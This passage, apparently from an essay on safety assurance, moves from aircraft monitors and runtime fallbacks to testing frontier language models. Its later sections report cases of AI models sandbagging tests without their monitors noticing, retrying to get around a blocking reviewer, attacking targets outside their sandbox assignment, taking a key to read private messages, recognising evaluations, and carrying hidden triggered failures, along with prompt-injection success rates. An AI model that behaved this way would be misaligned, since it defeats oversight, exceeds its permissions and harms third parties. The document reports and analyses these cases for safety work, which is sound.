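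A factor of 50 is tolerable for deciding whether a danger deserves attention, but too large for showing that a system meets a limit such as $10^{-9}$. The largest simulated deployment was also less than a thousand times the size of the test, because checking a forecast for billions of requests would require running that many.

Angell and colleagues combined this approach with importance sampling. They used 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst of the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This test was fairly easy because the second group was little more than twice as large as the first, and a random split puts rewordings of the same request in both groups.

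### When use changes

Every estimate in this section belongs to a distribution. If $D$ describes the tests and $D'$ the actual use, and no input is more than $k$ times as likely in use as in testing, then

$$R_{\text{avg}}(D') \le k \, R_{\text{avg}}(D).$$

Three million passes in a row support an upper bound of one in a million on the failure rate under $D$. If some kind of input becomes $k = 1000$ times more common after release, the bound rises to one in a thousand. For an input that never occurs under $D$, no finite $k$ exists, so the tests give no bound.

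Ordinary changes can make $k$ large, as when users adopt a new phrase or a car company expands to a snowy city. Deliberately chosen inputs make it larger still. If an attacker finds one failing prompt with probability $10^{-30}$ under $D$ and sends only that prompt, the failure rate rises from negligible to 1. Jones and colleagues assume that attackers do not adapt to the model, but acknowledge that real ones may.

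Testers can choose a broader $D$ in advance. Wu and Hilton suggest one that gives some probability to every input that might occur in use, partly to catch a model that behaves well only when it appears to be under test. This keeps $k$ finite, but the estimated failure probability then has to be correspondingly small. To bound the harm from a prompt with probability $10^{-30}$, testers would have to show that the total failure probability is below $10^{-30}$, but the experiments on small models stopped at $10^{-9}$.

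## Making failures recoverable with a monitor and a fallback

Sampling cannot bound the effect of a hostile prompt, and engineers cannot prove a property of a set of images they cannot define, but they can sometimes make such inputs harmless. A learned component controls the machine, a monitor checks the machine's state, and a fallback takes over in time to prevent an accident. The component's input and the reason for its mistake then don't matter, so engineers don't have to search its inputs. They do have to know how late the fallback can take over and still prevent an accident.

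### The recoverable set

Write $x$ for the state of the machine, such as its position and speed, $u$ for an action, and $d$ for a disturbance, such as a gust, from a set $D$ that engineers have agreed to allow for. One step later the machine is in state $f(x, u, d)$. The *recoverable set* $R$ is the largest set of states that contains no failures and satisfies this condition:

$$\text{for every } x \in R \text{ there is a } u \text{ such that } f(x,u,d) \in R \text{ for every } d \in D.$$

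From any state in $R$, some action avoids failure whatever the disturbance and leaves the machine in a state where the same is true. The action has to work for every disturbance because a pilot moves the controls without knowing what the next gust will be.

A computer can find $R$ by elimination. It first removes the failures, then any state where every action might lead to one already removed, and repeats the second step until there is nothing left to remove. For example, a car might move a whole number of cells per step towards a wall and be able to reduce its speed by one before each step. If it is 2 cells away at a speed of 3, it will hit the wall even if it brakes, so the computer removes that state. If it is 5 cells away at a speed of 4, braking leaves it 2 cells away at a speed of 3, and not braking leaves it even closer and faster, so the computer removes this state one round later.

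In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), software dependability researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby use the similar idea of a *viability domain*, a region of operation in which a system stays safe. They point out that engineers can often recognise such a region from a few external measurements. For example, a nuclear plant's protection system monitors pressure, temperature and flow without tracking the core in detail.

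The definition gives an exact meaning to a test pilot's judgement that a state is "recoverable with average skill". The state is in $R$ when the available actions are those of an average pilot, delays included. The T188C's flat spin was, as far as Wallis could tell, outside $R$ with the flight controls alone, but it was inside $R$ once the recovery parachute counted as an action. A test pilot can check only one state at a time and try only some of the possible actions. A computer can check every state and action in a model, but the model has to be accurate, and Hoff found no method that reliably predicts spins.

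### Braking in time

A car travelling at speed $v$ whose brakes take effect after a delay $t$, and then slow it at a rate $a$, needs a stopping distance of

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, the stopping distance is $10 + 40 = 50$ metres. A monitor that starts to brake 50 metres from a stationary obstacle stops the car just as it reaches the obstacle. A real monitor would add a margin. The car stops even if the planner, the program that chooses its path, misclassified the obstacle as a shadow or received no picture at all.

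The guarantee is only as good as the numbers in the formula. The table changes one of them at a time.

| Conditions | Distance needed | Impact speed if the monitor brakes at 50 m |
|---|---|---|
| As above | 50 m | 0 |
| Delay of 1 second | 60 m | 10 m/s |
| Wet road, braking at 3 m/s² | 77 m | 12.6 m/s |
| Ice, braking at 1 m/s² | 210 m | 17.9 m/s |
| Initial speed of 30 m/s | 105 m | 23.5 m/s |

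The calculation also assumes that the car holds its speed during the delay, but an untrusted planner might accelerate. At 3 metres per second squared, the car would travel 10.4 metres in that half-second and reach 21.5 metres per second. It would then need another 46.2 metres to stop, so the monitor has to act at 57 metres instead of 50.

A person may also step into the road only 30 metres ahead. To allow for this, the monitor has to limit the car's speed beforehand. Solving

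$$0.5v + \frac{v^2}{10} = 30$$

gives a limit of 15 metres per second. If a person could step out at any distance, however short, only a stationary car would be in the recoverable set. Designers therefore have to assume some limit on what other people will do.

Recovery takes longer when the fallback is a person. If a driver needs ten seconds to take over and start braking, a car travelling at 20 metres per second needs 240 metres to stop on a dry road. The monitor then has to detect the obstacle from much further away.

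Engineers can test these assumptions in the ordinary way, even though the planner's inputs are open-ended. Delay, grip and speed have ranges, and the stopping distance always increases with a longer delay, less grip or a higher speed. The worst case is therefore the longest delay, the least grip and the highest speed in those ranges.

### The monitor, the switching rule and the fallback

In the 1990s the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed the *Simplex* architecture, which combines a complex controller that performs well with a simple one that engineers can verify. Sha cited the Boeing 777 as an example of the principle because its complex flight-control software had a simpler backup based on the control laws of the older 747.

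A Simplex system has to switch before the simple controller loses its ability to recover. Let $b$ be this fallback and $R_b$ the set of states from which it can keep the machine safe indefinitely. At every step, the monitor does the following:

1. It calculates where the complex controller's proposed action could take the machine under every disturbance in $D$.
2. If all the resulting states are in $R_b$, it lets the action go ahead.
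3. Otherwise, it uses the fallback's action.

A machine that starts in $R_b$ remains in $R_b$ after each step, whichever controller acted, so it never fails. The proof requires no assumptions about the complex controller.

$R_b$ is usually smaller than $R$, because the fallback may not use the best available action. If a car's fallback can only brake, it has to intervene 50 metres from an obstacle, even if the car could still swerve around it at 30. A fallback that could also swerve would intervene less often but would be harder to verify. Designers also have to decide when to hand control back. If they do so as soon as the car re-enters $R_b$, the two controllers may alternate rapidly.

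Engineers call this approach *runtime assurance*. In 2017, ASTM published a standard practice for it, F3269, which initially covered unmanned aircraft. The practice separates a complex function, which engineers need not verify fully, from the monitor, switch and recovery functions that limit what the complex function can do. A stick pusher works on the same principle, with the pilot in place of the complex function.

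### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they have lost consciousness, become disoriented or concentrated too hard on a target. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of F-16 losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to these crashes. The US Air Force, Lockheed Martin and NASA developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) to prevent them.

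The system uses satellite positioning and a stored map of the terrain. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Congressional report commends AFRL for life saving collision avoidance technology*, it compares the ground with the aircraft's projected path and starts an automatic recovery at the last instant. In a simplified example, a jet dives at 250 metres per second, 30 degrees below the horizontal. It takes one second to roll upright, losing 125 metres of height, and then curves upward with an acceleration of 40 metres per second squared, losing another

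$$\frac{250^2}{40} \times (1 - \cos 30^\circ) \approx 209 \text{ metres}.$$

The system therefore has to act at least 334 metres above flat ground, or 459 metres if the roll takes two seconds. The calculation is the same whether the pilot is unconscious or looking at a target.

The Air Force began fitting the system to F-16s in September 2014. Air Force Magazine reports that it saved two pilots within four months, the first by pulling the aircraft out of a steep strafing attack a split second before impact. Thuloweit's *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* describes a later save of a trainee who had lost consciousness under acceleration. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 saves and 13 pilots.

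This is good evidence that a monitor can rescue people in service, but a count of saves doesn't include the crashes that the system failed to prevent. The laboratory says that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of ground collisions. Supporting that figure with 95% confidence from service records alone would require 149 successes in a row. Twelve successes in twelve attempts would support only about 78%. The claim presumably also relies on analysis of past accidents.

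The wider adoption of Auto GCAS shows how much a fallback depends on the rest of the machine. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* reported in September 2026 that the US Navy would begin fitting it to two types of jet. NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains that Taiwan's older F-16s have analogue flight controls, which engineers had to adapt before Auto GCAS could move them. One of these aircraft, not yet fitted with the system, crashed into the sea in January 2026. A former instructor warned against assuming that Auto GCAS would have saved the pilot, because it takes its data from the aircraft's mission computer and cannot work if that computer fails.

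### Safety nets for neural networks

A monitor can also check whether a neural network has received an input that it is known to get wrong. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built such monitors for two simplified collision-avoidance systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents. A table already gave the correct advice for every point on a grid of possible encounters. They built each safety net as follows:

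1. They trained networks on the whole table.
2. They ran the networks at every grid point and stored each point where the advice was wrong, along with the correct advice.
3. At run time, the system rounds the encounter to the nearest grid point. It uses the stored advice if that point is among the corrections, and the network's advice otherwise.

| | Turns | Climbs and descents |
|---|---|---|
| Networks | 40 | 9 |
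| Grid points | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Network already correct | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Size of the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Size of the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |
| Training time | 77 hours | 269 hours |

The combined system agrees with the table at every grid point, however bad the network is, because a worse network only needs more corrections. It answers in less than a ten-thousandth of a second on an ordinary processor, which is fast enough because aircraft need new advice only about once a second.

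Christensen and colleagues compare the sizes of their nets with the 4,096 MiB or more that ACAS X would need for its table. The comparison favors the nets because they cover a much smaller grid. One byte is enough to record which of nine pieces of advice is correct, so a plain list of the advice at every point on that smaller grid would take about 35 MiB for climbs and descents and 2 MiB for turns, less than the nets themselves. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a more compact format would reduce the larger net to about 20 MiB. They also acknowledge that the full systems would have about 30 times as many grid points per network for climbs and descents and over 20,000 times as many for turns, and would need considerably larger nets.

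The guarantee holds only at the grid points. The turning system has 41 values for the other aircraft's bearing, which would be 9 degrees apart if evenly spaced, so rounding to the nearest value could change the bearing by up to 4.5 degrees. Christensen and colleagues note that an earlier kind of safety net used formal verification to cover continuous regions, as the ACAS Xu proofs do.

The method also needs a complete table of correct answers. Nobody has one for a runway camera or a chatbot, and if the table contains a mistake, the safety net reproduces it. Safety nets are therefore useful mainly for compressing a rule engineers already know.

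### Trusted parts around an untrusted one

In *AI Assurance Needs a Systems Engineering Approach*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2025) argue that engineers should concentrate on using AI safely instead of trying to make the AI itself safe. Engineers can justify confidence in ordinary software because they know how it works, but they do not know how a trained network works. Further training may suppress some faults, but a language model can have a huge number of rare defects. Bloomfield and Rushby would treat the network as an untrusted black box and check it while it runs with external guards, preferably built from conventional software.

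If a network creates a dangerous situation once in 1,000 hours, a guard that misses one such situation in a million reduces the accident rate to $10^{-9}$ per hour. By the rule of three, testers could support the guard's miss rate with 3 million simulated emergencies, whereas supporting the accident rate by testing the whole system would take 3 billion hours. If the guard is simple enough, they may be able to prove that it works.

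Bloomfield and Rushby trace software-related accidents of modern aircraft, such as those of the 737 MAX, to flaws in the safety requirements. They attribute none to a failure to verify that the software met those requirements. This is encouraging for anyone building a guard to a given specification, but it also means that most of the risk may lie in deciding what the guard should do.

Getting the guard the information it needs is a harder problem. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives a favourable example, a geofence that keeps a drone inside a permitted area. The geofence needs the drone's position but does not have to interpret images. A guard against collisions has to detect what is ahead, which may require machine learning. If fog hides a pedestrian from both the planner and the guard, multiplying their separate failure rates gives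 far too low an estimate of how often both fail together.

Giving the guard different sensors or a separately developed network should help. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that such diversity generally improves reliability, but warn that it is very difficult to say by how much. Some guards therefore still have a learned component that needs testing, although its task can be simpler than the planner's. A guard may only need to detect that something solid is ahead, whereas a planner also has to predict where that object will go.

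### Needless takeovers

A monitor that intervenes too readily can cause accidents. A car that brakes hard for a plastic bag may be hit from behind, and a fighter that pulls up without cause may ruin an attack. Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, therefore lists two requirements for Auto GCAS: it must prevent ground collisions, and it should activate only when it has to. Acting at the last instant helps avoid unnecessary activations but leaves less room for error in preventing collisions.

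Suppressing false alarms may use up the time needed for recovery. In March 2018 an automated Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The NTSB found that the car's sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The car was then travelling at about 19 metres per second and was more than 100 metres away from her. By the formula above, it needed about 46 metres to stop. But the software repeatedly changed its classification of her and failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

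Uber's automated driving system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, when the car could no longer stop in time. It then waited another second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to avoid braking for false alarms. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking, which could have acted as a separate monitor, to switch off during automated driving. The woman was in the recoverable region when the sensors first detected her, but the system spent the available time classifying her.

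MCAS on the 737 MAX shows the opposite error, intervening when it was not needed. It was fairly simple, conventionally engineered software, but a simple monitor can be as dangerous as a complex controller if it has enough authority and relies on bad data.

### Detecting departures from the domain

A monitor built for known hazards may not recognise a new one. Thomas Dietterich, a machine learning researcher at Oregon State University, distinguishes closed worlds, where designers can list the hazards and put a safety margin around each, from open worlds, where unfamiliar things keep appearing. *AI in Open Worlds* (Dietterich, 2024) gives the example of an automated car encountering a Onewheel, a one-wheeled electric board that the car's designers might not have considered. If the car could detect that the board was unfamiliar, it could slow down before anyone knew whether the board was dangerous.

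One way to detect novelty is to measure how far an input is from the training data. Distances between raw pixels are not useful for this, so researchers compare the features that a network has learned. But the network learns only the features it needs for its task, and these may not distinguish new kinds of input from familiar ones. When Dietterich and a colleague trained a network on six classes of image and showed it four other classes, many of the new images had features similar to those of the old ones.

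Dietterich's explanation is that these networks detect the absence of familiar features, not the presence of new ones. A network trained without elephants gives an elephant a low score because few of the features it learned are present, not because it detects the trunk. This kind of detector can therefore miss an added feature. A network trained on elephants would still recognise an elephant with wings, since all the familiar features are there. The detector may also raise a false alarm when another object hides some of a familiar object's features.

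Dietterich reports scores between 0.73 and 0.91 for a detector of this kind. The score is the probability that the detector rates a random new image as stranger than a random familiar one, so guessing would score 0.5. When novelty is rare, even good detectors produce many false alarms, and a car that braked at every alarm would be undrivable. In an earlier project to identify freshwater insects, Dietterich's group estimated that its system would miss 20% of new kinds and wrongly flag 20% of known ones. At those rates, if one image in 1,000 were new, a million images would produce 800 correct alarms and 199,800 false ones.

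Training on much more varied data should improve the features, but Dietterich (2025), in *Can We Make Machine Learning Safe for Safety-Critical Systems?*, says that no method is guaranteed to detect all novelty. He treats safety as a continuing task of control, in which people look for anomalies and near misses and redesign the system before these cause harm. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, likewise say that a safety argument has to address the detection of unfamiliar data throughout a system's life.

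Some near misses do not appear in the system's records. If a car must stay at least two metres from pedestrians and a pedestrian jumps out of its way, the car may record a gap of more than two metres and therefore no near miss. To recognise the near miss, the car would have to estimate what would have happened if the pedestrian had stayed put. Dietterich calls such an event a counterfactual near miss and describes the subject as unstudied.

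### Tasks without a safe state

Detecting trouble early is useful only if the system can then do something safe. A car can usually stop, although stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard. An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, so its fallback must be able to fly and land. A surgical robot that switches off halfway through an operation may leave the patient worse off than if it had continued.

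In the definition above, a task has no safe state if every available action can eventually lead to failure under some allowed disturbance. The recoverable set is then empty, so the monitor has nothing to preserve. Engineers can add actions, as Cirrus did with its parachute, or restrict the disturbances by operating only in mild conditions. If neither is possible, Bloomfield and Rushby suggest designing the system to fail into a state of minimum loss and planning how to recover from there. Software agents can also take irreversible actions, such as publishing a secret. A monitor has to intervene before such an action because no fallback can undo it.

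## What remains of worst-case testing for general-purpose models

The monitor in a fighter jet protects one known machine from one known danger, but the developer of a general-purpose language model doesn't know which systems the model will be used with or which dangers will arise. People use these models to draft letters, to interpret medical results and, as *agents*, to operate other software over many steps. The developer can't state an operational design domain, because the product is supposed to accept any request. Developers have still looked for substitutes for each step of a worst-case test programme, beginning with the set of conditions.

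### Bounding what the model can do

A developer can try to show that a model could not cause a particular harm whatever people asked it, without listing everything they might ask. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) calls this an *inability argument*, meaning that the system is incapable of something even without any safeguards. (Frontier AI means the most capable current general-purpose models.) If a model cannot find flaws in well-protected software, it won't help an attacker find one in reply to any of the $10^{470}$ possible 100-word messages.

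Goemans and colleagues work the argument out for cyberattacks. The developer does the following:

1. It describes the ways in which the model could help an attacker, naming the attacker, the method and the target each time.
2. It selects the ones that demand the least skill.
3. It chooses test tasks that represent this skill, such as exercises in which the model has to break into a practice computer and retrieve a hidden text.
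4. It measures the model on these tasks and explains why a poor score means that the model would also fail in the real world.

Here the developer looks for the easiest harmful task, because a model that fails it should also fail the harder ones. A test pilot instead looks for the hardest condition, expecting an aircraft that passes there to pass in easier ones. Both inferences depend on ranking cases by difficulty. Physics can be used to show that an aft load makes an aircraft harder to fly, but no comparable theory ranks tasks by how hard a language model will find them.

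Like the inputs, the possible harms may be impossible to list in full. Goemans and colleagues think that developers can enumerate the important kinds of known cyberattack, but that it may be impossible to foresee new ones. They propose watching for new attacks after release and revising the argument if any appear.

Evidence that a model can't do a task is also only as strong as the testers' efforts to get the model to do it. Testers can try only some of the ways to draw out a model's abilities, so their best score is a lower bound on what it can do, but the argument requires an upper bound.

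### OpenAI's worst-case study

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, an *open-weight* model, which anyone can download and train further because its trained parameters are public. Tests of the released version therefore show little about what a determined user could turn it into. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tried to build the most dangerous version itself before the release.

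They assumed an adversary who had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not create a comparable model from scratch. They trained one version to stop refusing requests, and others to do as well as possible in biology and cybersecurity. They used OpenAI's most effective training methods, reasoning that few outsiders could do better.

They compared the results mainly with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had already judged to be below the level it calls High. For biology, High means that a model can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the altered gpt-oss was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too.

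| Test | Altered gpt-oss |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's four biology tests | One point above o3 on one test, below it on the others |
| Four outside biology tests | Similar to o3 on average |
| Professional-level hacking exercises | Slight gain from the training, within the margin of error; below o3 |
| Five simulated computer networks | No successes without hints, the same as o3 |

One of the biology tests shows why the released version was the wrong one to measure. That version scored 0 because it refused to answer, whereas the altered version exceeded the experts' baseline of about 20%. On another test, of finding errors in laboratory procedures, even the altered version scored below the experts.

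The extra training helped much less in cybersecurity. The original model had never refused those tasks, and it failed mostly because of general weaknesses such as poor time management and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 367 attempts at each professional-level exercise to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would be feasible in private but conspicuous on somebody else's live system.

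OpenAI released the model after its internal safety group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach High in either field, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

This is a much stronger test than asking the finished model dangerous questions, but it still gives only a lower bound. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training data were small and incomplete and their tools simple. The assumption that outsiders can't do better than OpenAI is reasonable in the month of release, but it gets weaker every year because training methods improve and the downloaded model remains available.

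OpenAI also relied on a comparison with other open-weight models, some of which already scored about as well as gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues warn against relying on this comparison alone. If each of five releases scores three points higher than the last, none of them stands out, but together they raise the score by 15 points.

Developers might instead make a model incapable of causing harm by leaving dangerous material out of its training data. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data for gpt-oss and found no substantial effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment, in which filtering out text on biological hazards made a model over ten times more resistant to later training in the subject than other safeguards did. It also concludes that nobody yet knows how to rigorously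 estimate a model's worst-case behaviour when users can tamper with it.

### When the model is capable

OpenAI can no longer use an inability argument for its most capable models in cybersecurity. In February 2026, it released the first model it treated as High in this field, according to its later account of its safeguards. In September 2026, it released GPT-6 Astra, its first model at the next level, Critical. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

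For such a model, a developer has to argue that safeguards will prevent the harm, or that the model will reliably choose not to cause it. A single unusual request can prove either claim wrong, so testers again have to consider the inputs they could ignore under the inability argument.

Open-weight models are likely to follow. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate that they are six months to a year behind the best closed models. If this holds for cybersecurity, an open-weight model would match OpenAI's first High model between August 2026 and February 2027. These dates are rough because the estimate concerns general capability. Wallace and colleagues had already warned that even small open models might reach High if progress continued at a similar pace.

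A low score may not reflect a model's ability. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without its monitors noticing. The experiments pushed the model to evade monitoring, so they don't show that it does so of its own accord. Training a model to get the highest score it can, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss, should make it harder for the model to hide an ability, but can't rule out that it is hiding one.

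### Searching for the worst answer

Once a model is capable of harm, testers have to search for the requests that produce it. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, made an early attempt to do this thoroughly in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022). Its researchers chose an artificial task with a clear failure. One model continued short stories, and a second model, the filter, had to block any continuation in which a character was physically hurt.

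They paid people to write descriptions of injuries that the filter would miss, trained the filter on the descriptions it missed, and repeated this for three rounds with varying amounts of computer assistance. They then measured how long it took to find a new failure.

| | Original filter | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure, unaided | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure, with software help | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
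| Injuries missed in ordinary stories | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |

Random testing could not detect the improvement. Both before and after it, two misses in 2,447 give an upper bound of about 0.26% on the miss rate at 95% confidence. The time to find a failure is a more sensitive measure, but it only describes how much effort an attack takes. Someone working unaided for eight hours would still find about 11 failures in the improved filter, compared with about 24 in the original.

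The measure also depends on who searches for failures. The hired writers tended to find borderline injuries, while the researchers, using the same software, found more blatant ones. Ziegler and colleagues concluded that their training had made the filter more robust to similar attacks but had not eliminated failures. The filter also blocked about a quarter of harmless continuations, but this did little harm because the story generator could produce another sentence.

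Developers now automate much of the search. OpenAI trains attacker models to find weaknesses in its other models, and keeps some attackers out of training to check whether the improvements extend to unfamiliar attacks. In one of its tests of Astra, the attackers get $n$ attempts, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of them. This is a worst-case score over the attempts, so it can fall but not rise as $n$ grows.

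The size of the budget matters a great deal. OpenAI reports that Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks in one set where someone had hidden malicious instructions in material that the model was reading, up from 96.23% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. If an attacker could make 1,000 independent attempts at those odds, the chance of at least one success would be

$$1 - 0.9979^{1000} \approx 88\%.$$

Real attempts aren't independent, since attacks on some weaknesses work every time and attacks on others never do. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems, therefore estimated how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts on particular scenarios. Within 15 attempts, its attacks succeeded against Astra in 8.5% of cases and against Sol in 27.0%.

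Under standard cryptographic assumptions, a model can contain hidden failures that no efficient test will find. *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026) measured a simpler case. A deliberately altered system made the same decisions as the original throughout an ordinary test set but caused harm in 81% of cases that activated the alteration.

### Actions that nobody can undo

An aeroplane that recovers from a spin is flying normally, but if a chatbot explains how to make a weapon, the reader keeps the explanation even if the developer corrects the model an hour later. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, the correction at least protects against the next request. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) points out that a correction to an open-weight model works only if the people who build on the model choose to adopt it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) cites a study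 in which well-meaning users could accidentally weaken a model's safeguards while adapting it.

Agents cause a wider range of harm, and people can repair only some of it. A company can restore a deleted file from a backup and may be able to reverse a payment, but it can't take back customer records that an agent has sent to a stranger. Testers therefore have to judge the whole sequence of actions as well as the final state. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies this rule to language models that handle emergencies in a simulated light aircraft. A model that breaks a safety constraint fails the task, even if it later returns the control to its earlier setting.

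Developers can also require an agent to ask the user before it does anything consequential. OpenAI tested such a policy in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and files that were easy to confuse. The table gives the percentage of unintended outcomes.

| Outcome | Sol, no policy | Sol, policy | Astra, no policy | Astra, policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any unintended outcome | 18.8 | 8.0 | 3.4 | 3.0 |
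| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0 | 7.4 | 6.8 | 4.3 |
| Data leak | 14.1 | 8.8 | 4.3 | 4.5 |
| Destructive action | 2.9 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Some rates exceed the overall figure, presumably because each rate covers only the tasks that could produce that outcome. The policy cut Sol's unauthorised transactions by about four-fifths. It helped Astra least with data leaks, where it made no real difference and where the harm is hardest to reverse.

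A policy of this kind is an instruction, and the agent might not follow it. Separate software can enforce the policy by denying the agent the means to violate it. In OpenAI's coding tool, a second model reviews certain commands and blocks those it considers unsafe. When testers started runs just after such a block, Sol tried to get around it in 5% of them, mostly by retrying something similar, and Astra in none. A person can review the commands instead, but someone who receives hundreds of requests a day may start approving them without reading them.

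### Containing an agent during a test

Testers normally put a dangerous agent in a *sandbox*, a set of isolated computers from which its actions should not reach anything real. Like a test pilot's altitude and recovery parachute, the sandbox is meant to limit the harm if a test goes wrong. In 2026 OpenAI found weaknesses in its own controls.

They came to light in what OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, named after a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident centered on difficult problems from ExploitGym, an academic set of hacking exercises. OpenAI cites it as a case in which its earlier models misbehaved more severely than usual. The company has begun to study how agents with separate tasks find one another and coordinate, partly because of what it observed in the incident.

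A sandbox has to withstand the ability the testers are trying to measure, and they don't know how strong that ability is until they have run the test. Pilots deal with the same problem by starting in milder conditions and working up. OpenAI has since isolated its tests more tightly and begun to monitor all tool use by Astra-based models inside the company, with staff on call who can stop a run.

OpenAI also based a new test on the Hugging Face incident, giving agents extremely hard hacking exercises and planting an easier target outside the assignment. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted target 55.4% of the time. Astra never attacked it, and solved the assigned exercise 1.3% of the time. In a sample of runs, Sol also speculated about contacting other agents 43% of the time, compared with under 4% for Astra. OpenAI cautions that the test covered only two planted services and is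 limited evidence about other tasks.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tried a different scenario, based on recent cases in which models attacked real open-source software projects. Other language models simulated a difficult cybersecurity test in which someone seemed to have left the internet on by accident. Astra attacked outside targets in 60 of 499 runs, for instance by trying to slip malicious code into a simulated software project. When the instructions explicitly ruled out using the internet, it still did so in 2 of 500 runs. Astra often tried to ask the user for permission, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

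Astra therefore stayed within its assignment in every run of OpenAI's scenario but attacked outside targets in 12% of runs of the first version of AISI's, although both scenarios tested for the same behavior.

### When the model recognises a test

A language model may detect a test from the wording of a task, as Volkswagen's software detected emissions tests, even though nobody programmed the model to do so. It may then behave differently in the test than in ordinary use, which breaks the premise that people will use the same system that engineers tested.

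Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, searched Astra's written reasoning for remarks about being under evaluation. At the highest reasoning setting, it found them in 50.6% of samples. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it observed were not substantial evidence either way, because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated and testing lasted only a few days.

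If testers could identify every aware run, awareness in half of them would be a manageable problem. Suppose that the model recognises the test in a share $a$ of runs, and that it misbehaves in a share $f$ of all runs. Even if all the misbehaviour happened in the unaware runs, its rate there would be at most

$$\frac{f}{1-a}.$$

With $f = 0.2\%$ and $a = 0.5$, the bound is 0.4%. But a model may recognise a test without saying so in its written reasoning. If it silently recognises 99% of tests, the bound rises to 20%, and if it recognises all of them, the tests give no bound. OpenAI also reports that Astra's written reasoning is less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information, so the 50.6% may considerably underestimate how often Astra was aware of being tested.

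Awareness of being tested can also make a model behave worse. AISI could not tell whether Astra attacked the simulated targets because it had realised they weren't real. If so, the results would be weaker evidence of how it behaves in real use. But AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before acting outside their assignments.

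Testers can try to make tests harder for models to recognise. OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks that its staff had given to earlier models, kept each conversation up to its last turn, and had Astra and Sol continue it with simulated tools. Another model was then given pairs of real and simulated continuations and asked to pick the real one. It picked Astra's simulated continuation 42.6% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. A monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 34 of Astra's continuations and 73 of Sol's. In one of the 34, Astra extracted a password-like key from a running service, without permission, to read private messages.

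The monitor gave neither model its most severe grade, the one for actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. By the rule of three, this supports a rate below about 1 in 18,000 for such actions, if the monitor recognises them. At that rate, a million tasks a day could include about 55 such actions. The bound also applies only to work like that of OpenAI's own staff.

### Safety cases and their critics

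Many researchers and some developers want to combine such incomplete evidence in a *safety case*. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines this as an organised argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended setting. The developer must state the objective, the argument, the evidence and the conditions under which the argument holds. The reviewer presumes the system is unsafe until the argument convinces them, much as the FAA treats an aeroplane as unrecoverable until its maker has shown otherwise.

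A safety case lets reviewers see where the argument is weak, but it doesn't supply the missing evidence. Buhl and colleagues sketch one objective of keeping the probability of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below $10^{-7}$ per year. Supporting this through experience alone would take 30 million years without such an event. Goemans and colleagues avoid numerical limits because nobody can currently evaluate them reliably for frontier AI.

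Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, object that AI researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. In older industries, engineers start a safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until the system retires, but most proposals for AI concentrate on the decision to release a finished model. Feakins and colleagues say that aircraft are safe because engineers made decisions throughout development to reduce the chance of harm, not because the aircraft didn't crash in tests.

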